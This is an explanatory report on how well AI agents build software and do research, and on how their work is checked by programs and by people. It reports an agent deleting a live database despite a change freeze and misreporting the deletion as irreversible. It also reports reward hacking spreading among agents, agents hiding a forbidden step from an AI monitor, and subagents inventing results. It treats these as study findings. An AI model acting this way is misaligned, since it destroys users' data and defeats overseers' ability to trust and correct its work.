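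The most demanding recent test of this kind is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for whether they would accept a change to a project they maintain. Many of the criteria cover requirements that the instructions leave out but a good contributor would infer. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. An agent that fails a single "blocking" criterion scores zero on the task. In October 2026, the best model scored 45.5%.

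| Model | Whole applications (Vibe Code Bench) | Changes fit to merge (FrontierCode 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.9% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86.2% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.0% | 17.7% |

The two percentages count different things, so the drop from one column to the other means little by itself. But Gemini 4 Argon does slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 at building from a careful description and far worse at meeting a maintainer's unstated standards, which suggests that these are partly separate skills. Human contributors might not do very well either, though Cognition gives no score for them. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and the audits behind these revisions often found subtle mistakes in the original code.

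No comparable scores exist for products that people depend on, but there have been incidents. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was more than a week into building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin later recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

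Lemkin had been giving the agent instructions for days, rather than in a single prompt, and the one it violated was clear. A decision about permissions and hosting would have protected the data. The clinic owner's prompt doesn't mention decisions of this kind, and few people without technical training would know to make them.

### Large programs with exact specifications

Agents have built programs far larger than a booking app with very little help when the specification was exact and a program could test the result. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three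 types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his effort into the environment they worked in. He found test suites, wrote programs to verify the results, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built automatic checks to prevent this. He doesn't say how many hours all this work took.

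One of Carlini's contributions, a new test, rescued the project. Compiling Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's work. The test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new one. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could work on a different bug. This method depended on GCC giving a reliable answer for any file, and the clinic has no such reference.

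The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's faults but did not fully succeed. More tests might have helped with some of them, but he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

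Epoch AI and METR turned this kind of project into a benchmark in June 2026. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original as often as it likes, and it also gets the documentation and some example tests. The new version must produce exactly the same output on every test, including hidden ones, which make up about a third of the total. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. (The best versions of gotree failed one obscure test out of 2,001, so they narrowly missed the benchmark's own standard.)

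Larger programs were harder. According to The Decoder's report *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Newer models have since come out. The original programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training, but Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had memorised.

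Nobody helped the agents during these runs, but researchers had already assembled hundreds or thousands of test cases for each program. More importantly, the original developers had spent years deciding what each program should do. Whenever the agent was unsure how gotree should treat a strange file, it could run the original to find out. The $251 paid for reimplementing decisions those developers had already made. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, highlights a similar point from compiler expert Chris Lattner's review of Carlini's project, that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming work for AI, while design and long-term maintenance matter more.

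A web browser is an intermediate case, because public standards describe in detail how pages should behave but not which features to build first. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor had worked on a browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Lin found that the agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model or the software coordinating them.

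Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains why. The final system needed no intervention once it had started, but the team kept rewriting the instructions between runs. When told to implement the standards, agents spent their time on features that hardly any website uses. They neglected speed until the instructions mentioned it. An early version had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin attributes to the original specification. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use, so it remained a demonstration despite its size.

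### More code, but far fewer extra releases

AI tools have increased developers' coding activity much more than the amount of software they release, which suggests that writing code is not the main obstacle to finishing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

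Part of that contrast arises because autonomous agents can't publish a release directly, so they add to the 180% increase in commits but not to the 30% increase in releases. Without them, commits still increase by about 140%, far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues favour a bottleneck explanation. A release needs code, but it also needs people to review changes, make the parts fit together and decide when the product is ready. If that human effort stays the same, extra code soon stops helping. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that code and human effort are poor replacements for each other. In their model, multiplying the supply of code by *A* then multiplies the output of the next stage by

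[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ measures how strongly that stage depends on code. If θ is one half, twice as much code raises output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and no amount of code raises it any further.

The estimate comes from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain, so it can't rule out other causes. AI tools may inflate the early measures by writing longer code than a person would. Developers may also use the tools for experiments they never meant to publish, or put more features into each release, so counting releases may miss some of the benefit. The study followed developers for only 30 weeks after they adopted a tool, and a new product can take longer.

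App store data suggest that slow human review isn't the only bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share had almost no users. These apps got past review, but they may be poor, or people may not find them or need them. Faster coding doesn't help much if the main difficulty is knowing what people want.

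The study leaves out tools such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who aren't developers, so it doesn't measure single-prompt generation. The developers in the study could at least review and release software themselves, while the clinic's owner would face the same stages with less experience.

### Which limits would a better model remove?

Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze because it failed to follow a clear instruction. An agent that fixes one copy of a bug and overlooks the next also fails despite having everything it needs in the code. Better models should make such failures rarer, and the rise from 20% to 94% on Vibe Code Bench suggests that they already have. Better scaffolds also help. Anthropic's *Harness design* describes an app-building system in which a separate agent evaluates the work. This evaluator is also a language model and tends to be generous,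 but the system's developer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own output.

Even a much better model could not work out how long a clinic has to keep its records if the answer depends on a contract in the owner's desk. This limit comes from the one-prompt format, and letting the agent ask questions removes most of it. The agent could also draft the specification and let the owner cross out what is wrong, which is much easier than writing one.

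Requirements that appear only in use are harder to deal with, because no conversation at the start would uncover them. But when a new version costs $22 and takes 41 minutes, the owner doesn't have to foresee everything. The receptionists can try the app for a morning with invented patients, and the owner can add what they learned to the prompt and have the agent build it again. Cursor's team worked in much the same way, rewriting the instructions between runs and leaving the agents alone during them. Rebuilding becomes harder once real patients have booked, because every new version has to preserve their appointments, and someone at the clinic has to decide when it is safe to switch.

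## Checking results by machine and by people

The most striking results that agents achieved alone in 2026 come from work that a program can check easily and correctly. Gotree could be checked this way, but the clinic's booking app could not.

### Many attempts and one reliable check

Suppose that an agent solves a hard problem in only 2% of its attempts. A single attempt is nearly worthless. But if a program can recognise a right answer, the agent can try 200 times and keep whatever passes. The chance of at least one right answer is then

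1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

and nobody has to read the failures. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which retries often aren't.

Developers can also train a model on the outcomes through reinforcement learning, which takes far more attempts than people could grade by hand.

All of this depends on the check being right. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct and f the share of wrong answers that the check lets through. If the check never rejects a correct answer, the share of passed answers that are correct is

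p ÷ [p + f(1 − p)]

If 2% of attempts are correct and a check passes one wrong answer in 1,000, then 95% of the answers that pass are correct. That share falls to 67% if the check passes one wrong answer in 100, and to 17% if it passes one in ten. Making more attempts doesn't raise the share, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Harder problems need better checks, because when only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, even the best of these three checks passes about as many wrong answers as right ones.

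### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, turns this into a continuous search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop. The kissing problem in geometry illustrates how it works. The problem is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping.

1. A person describes the goal in words and writes two programs. One is a naive solution that places a few balls. The other is an evaluator, which rejects any arrangement with overlapping balls and otherwise counts them.
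2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and asks a language model to change them.
3. It runs each changed program, and the evaluator scores the arrangement.
4. Programs with valid arrangements and high counts join the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve evolves separate populations of programs side by side, or keeps good programs that differ in length or complexity, because the search could get stuck on one idea if only the best program were kept.

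The evaluator's speed limits how many candidates the search can test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems, notes that the evaluators' total computing time grows in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. One processor can run 86,400 one-second checks a day, but only 48 checks that each involve half an hour of training.

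No person takes part in the loop itself, but setting it up can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months reshaping their problem statements because the first ones, such as a request for a better bound on kissing numbers, often didn't lead AlphaEvolve to good solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar experience with a search for better probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before starting a larger run, the researchers would run a small search, test the results on measures it had not optimised, and work out why those measures lagged behind the score it had optimised.

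### Proofs, physics and alignment research

In September 2026, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents over 88 hours to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The agents found a smooth flow that breaks down in finite time under a smooth external force. OpenAI produced the proof in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check step by step.

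OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release on October 6. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean in mathematics, counts 722 papers in the release, about 45% of them with Lean code. Later that month, OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its main library have full confidence in that proof.

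Physics has no equivalent of Lean, but a calculation with a numerical answer is almost as easy to check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and its own scripts, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27. Each agent had only one run, so the three-problem gap between Astra and Opus could be luck. Most of the problems involve extending a known method to a new case, the kind of work a supervisor might give a new research student.

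Several of Astra's answers at first looked wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. Without the recheck, Astra's score would have been too low. Physics benchmarks seem prone to this problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score. As agents improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the answer key, and someone will have to identify them.

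Agents can also do experimental research when a score is available. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the small model for about 30 minutes, get a score, and post the result and its code to a forum that all five could read. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

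(score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 60%, 60% and 0% would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On all seven problems the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Starting an agent from a researcher's idea gave no better results than letting it choose its own.

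This is good evidence that agents can find effective methods cheaply, but the comparison was uneven. The agents made progress by seeing their scores and revising their ideas, which the researchers couldn't do. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per problem. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the truth, while the best of four (about the number of human ideas per problem) would be one above. Luck can't explain the whole result, since the top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search, and people refine what the agents find.

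### What a passed check leaves open

Lean can check that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the statement it proves is the intended one. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3). The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because an agent can prove it and every check will pass.

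Of 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said otherwise. Still, someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume too much. (OpenAI has also retracted three papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error.)

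Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

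Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, worries that people who build on such libraries without reviewing them will lose track of what the theorems mean, even though the code still compiles. He calls this "semantic debt". Agents can make it worse by gradually changing a statement while they work on its proof. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, call this "statement drift". They used a shared plan, repeated review and human supervision to prevent it. Their agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days and corrected several conditions and error bounds in the published human proof.

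The most prominent case is OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, which an outside committee of five experts checked. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports on the result. Because a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, the committee concentrated on whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, since a different theory might also have satisfied it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

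The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction is based on. A proof checker could not have detected this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea first.

A theorem may be correct and properly credited without anyone understanding it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, mathematicians including Timothy Gowers wrote a shorter version that people could follow. The Riemann hypothesis proof still needs that kind of explanation.

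Scores in experimental work are less conclusive than proofs, because a benchmark only approximates what people want. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. It did when they used several benchmarks that measured the same fault in different ways. People chose those benchmarks, and the agents' success depended on that choice.

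### Cheating spreads among agents

An agent that searches for a high score may find a flaw in the scoring instead of a solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn it from each other. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems where one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

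Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, marked accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record may give agents a working method as well as implied permission to cheat, and that a "rejected" label removes only the permission.

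Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. A test that cannot be passed honestly is also an unusually strong temptation to cheat. The results are still a warning for shared searches like the one Chen and colleagues ran, because a forum that spreads the best methods would also spread a cheat that scored well. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of their 1,601 runs in which they found cheating.

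Some precautions look promising. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. Starting with a fresh agent also helped. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70% of the time. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat. Deleting rejected cheats from a shared record is probably safer than labeling them and leaving them there.

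### Three human gates in social science

Many research results can't be checked by running a test program. To decide whether a health insurance scheme improved people's health, for example, someone has to judge an argument about cause and effect. HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system of AI agents for this kind of work, stops at three "gates" for a person's decision. The person selects the research question, then reviews the identification strategy (the argument for why the data would show a cause and not just a correlation), and finally decides whether to publish. The first two decisions come before the person sees the final estimates, which makes it harder to choose a question or method to suit the answer.

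*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared HLER with a version without gates. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four large datasets. Three experts judged the output without knowing which version had produced it. They found a critical flaw in 72 of 100 ungated runs and 16 of 100 HLER runs. Invented references or other fabrications were the main flaw in 21 ungated runs and 3 HLER runs.

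In one HLER run, the agents tried to estimate how a rural insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural people who had joined with people in cities. This comparison only works if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed clearly that they weren't. The AI reviewers reported the problem but understated its severity and suggested repairs that did not solve it. At the last gate, the person refused to approve the study.

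Refusals like that count as successes in the 16% failure rate. A person who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero, so the figure measures how well HLER keeps bad papers from getting out, not how often it produces good ones. The experts judged the identification strategy credible in only 65 of the 100 HLER runs.

The 72% and 16% also don't isolate the effect of the human gates. HLER processed data and computed estimates with fixed programs, while in the ungated version the model wrote that code itself. Zhu and colleagues separated the two features in a smaller experiment with 20 runs per cell:

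| Share of runs with a critical flaw | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and estimates | 20% | 35% |
| Model writes the code | 45% | 70% |

Across all cells, runs with gates failed 13 times in 40 and runs without them failed 21 times in 40, a difference that could still be due to chance. Runs with fixed programs failed 11 times in 40, compared with 23 in 40 when the model wrote the code, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. The gates probably helped, but the evidence that fixed programs helped is stronger.

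Software can also prevent some of the problems a gatekeeper would otherwise have to catch. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports an earlier test in which 87% of the model's research questions were feasible when it was first given an automatic summary of the dataset, compared with 41% when it was given only the dataset's name and general topic. Many of the infeasible questions relied on variables that weren't in the data.

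### What happened to review when output doubled

People who check AI-assisted work need enough time to review it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered staff in June 2025 to double their output using AI. Ten months later, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer had roughly doubled, and the total was 3.1 times that of early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5.

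| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of changes also grew, the shares understate the increase in changes without human review. Of every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 changes had grown to 310, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

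Quality did not suffer by the available measures. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The missing reviews may not have been catching much. But these measures are coarse. A good reviewer would object to a design that makes the program harder to change next year, and that problem wouldn't show up as a reversal within a few months.

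*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code changes in open-source AI projects on GitHub. It found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and typically eight percentage points fewer of the changes with such signs. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor. Among the contributors with the most automated work, called "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The decline in human review may therefore come mostly from a few people who produce far more code than anyone can read.

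### Automation bias

People who have time to check a machine's output may still rely on it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event only 59% of the time, while those without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. Both groups could plainly see the gauges, which were working correctly. Students with the aid also made the error of following its advice when the gauges showed it was wrong.

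The first of these errors is harder to guard against in code review. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. That protects them from bad advice, but not from bugs that the AI reviewer misses. A person who sees that the AI has raised no objections and approves the change is in the same position as the students whose aid stayed silent.

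The figures from He and colleagues could reflect automation bias but don't demonstrate it, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment. The company could test for this bias by planting known bugs in some changes, hiding the AI's review from half of the reviewers, and comparing how many bugs each group caught. In the reproducibility experiment described earlier, which comes closest to such a test, the teams with an AI assistant found fewer major errors than the teams without one.

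### When an AI reviewer could take over

Whether an AI reviewer can replace a person depends heavily on how much their mistakes overlap, which the person's accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose that the AI misses 10% of serious errors and the person misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 3% of errors get past both, and removing the person would more than triple that, to 10%. But if both find the same errors difficult, and the person misses 90% of those the AI misses, 9% get past both. Removing the person would then raise the share of undetected errors only to 10%, which may be worth accepting to save the person's time.

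The same arithmetic applies when one AI checks another. In Chen and colleagues' system, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each method and also served as the monitor that approved it before it ran. Some agents that cheated hid a forbidden step to get past the monitor. Such a monitor can catch carelessness and obvious violations, as Vaid's reviewer did, even if it shares the agent's misunderstandings. It may also find a real fault that nobody then fixes.

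*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents an AI verifier that examined 11 OpenAI preprints, each on a central problem in its field, and found substantial mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. Such mistakes are often repairable, so some of the results may still be true, but the finding suggests that a laboratory shouldn't rely only on its own models to review their work. Models from different companies may also miss many of the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text, though the extent of this overlap is still unclear.

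A laboratory could measure what human review adds to its own work by planting errors, having people and AI review the results separately, and counting the errors that only the people found. If almost none of those errors are of a given kind, such as coding slips, people can stop looking for that kind. By that standard, mathematicians can already leave the steps of a Lean proof to the computer. The Yang–Mills committee's findings suggest that people still need to check what the theorem means and who deserves credit for it, though both checks partly involve comparing texts, which AI does well. Not having to follow every step gives people more time for these checks.

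## Choosing questions and judging when they are answered

A proof checker can confirm an answer, but someone first has to choose a question worth answering. Research judgement is the ability to choose such questions, decide what evidence would settle them, and recognise when an approach has failed or a result is good enough to stop.

### Four decisions with slow feedback

All of these decisions come up in the experiment on training a small language model with short texts first. The researcher must decide whether cheaper training for small models is worth a month of computing that could be used elsewhere. Settling whether the method works takes a fair comparison, enough repeats to rule out luck, and an idea of how large a gain would matter. If the gain disappears, the researcher must choose between repairing the method and dropping the idea. If it holds up, they must judge whether results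 from one model and one collection of texts would convince a sceptical colleague.

Training an AI to choose research questions is difficult because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. If it takes six months to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, 10,000 scores would take 5,000 years of project time. Laboratories could run many projects at once, but each one is expensive and its outcome is ambiguous. A project can fail because of poor execution even when the question was good, and nobody finds out what the rejected questions would have led to.

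*Atria Dawn* (2026), which describes the development of an AI model for research and engineering, gives another reason. Experienced researchers can rule out many unproductive attempts before putting much effort into them. To do that, they have to recognise when an earlier experience applies to a new problem, which is harder than remembering the experience.

Some researchers use their peers' approval as a substitute for a project's eventual value, which takes longer to establish. *TastyBench* measures how quickly a paper collects citations. Its developers found leading models quite bad at predicting this, but suspected that citations are a flawed measure. A paper on a fashionable topic may be cited quickly even if it teaches readers little. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' soundness scores to label 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the machine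 learning conference ICLR.

New experiments are also hard to score because there is no recorded result to compare them with. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested whether a language model could stand in for the laboratory by replaying requests that real laboratories had made. Given only a description of the task, the model deviated from the real record on 41% of requests, while a purpose-built agent acting as the laboratory's "twin" deviated on 2%. Such twins could provide much faster feedback, but replaying old requests can't show how accurate they are on experiments nobody has run.

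### Six days on a researcher's own question

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of test, which they call a shadow evaluation. Their project, CRUX, gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the results. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

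Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the "personas" of language models, the characters they take on, and how far developers can control them. The other, known as TabPFN after a type of model, was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. A model that predicts hospital stays might face this problem when the hospital opens a children's ward. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

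Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for AI chips, its own computer and full web access. It could delegate work to subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

The authors rejected both papers:

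| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 ("Reject") | 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject") |

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

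People intervened three times, without giving the agents a research idea. They patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

Both graders also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The Personas agent even produced a minor result that interested the authors. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not. The agents' serious problems began when their first ideas didn't work.

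### How the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five kinds of failure. One was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents tested reasonable hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and when the hypotheses failed, they presented that as a finding. The TabPFN agent, for example, found that a few signals inside the model did not reveal changes in the data, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

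A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a negative result gives an agent little reason to discard an idea. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the test would detect a real effect only 20% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance that the idea is right from 50% to 46%. If the test would detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result lowers that chance to 10%.

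The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Across 15 rounds of revision, the review subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. It pointed out, for example, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't prove that nothing would work. The agents needed a stronger test or a different way of framing the question, but they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. According to David Africa, one of the Personas graders, the agent replaced each hypothesis it gave up with a narrower and duller one. The AI reviews listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Both agents also trusted the most lenient reviewing tool too much, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

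The agents were bad at abandoning dead ends. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but after five hours it settled on the first, which had shown some basic positive results. Either agent could have given the problem to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did this. The assignment may be partly to blame, since it required a paper and didn't let the agents report that they had no answer, but they had plenty of time to try something else before writing one.

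Both agents misjudged their resources and left more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learn from records of human work, and people can't reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

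Finally, the agents lost track of instructions. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. One agent never used its paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool. Better software could easily fix some of these failures, for example with a short script that counts pages, but a script can't judge whether an agent's whole approach is interesting.

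The agents were honest about their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The Personas agent overturned its own main claim by running a fair comparison with a rival method. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case. The agents could therefore recognise when a claim had failed but were much worse at deciding what to do next.

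### What two papers can establish

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the model developer's scaffold. If the agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work. The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution.

This time the agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and began testing its chosen solution at scale only when most of the money was gone. It did find and use a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The repeat makes it less likely that one faulty scaffold caused the failures, although it covered only one of the two questions.

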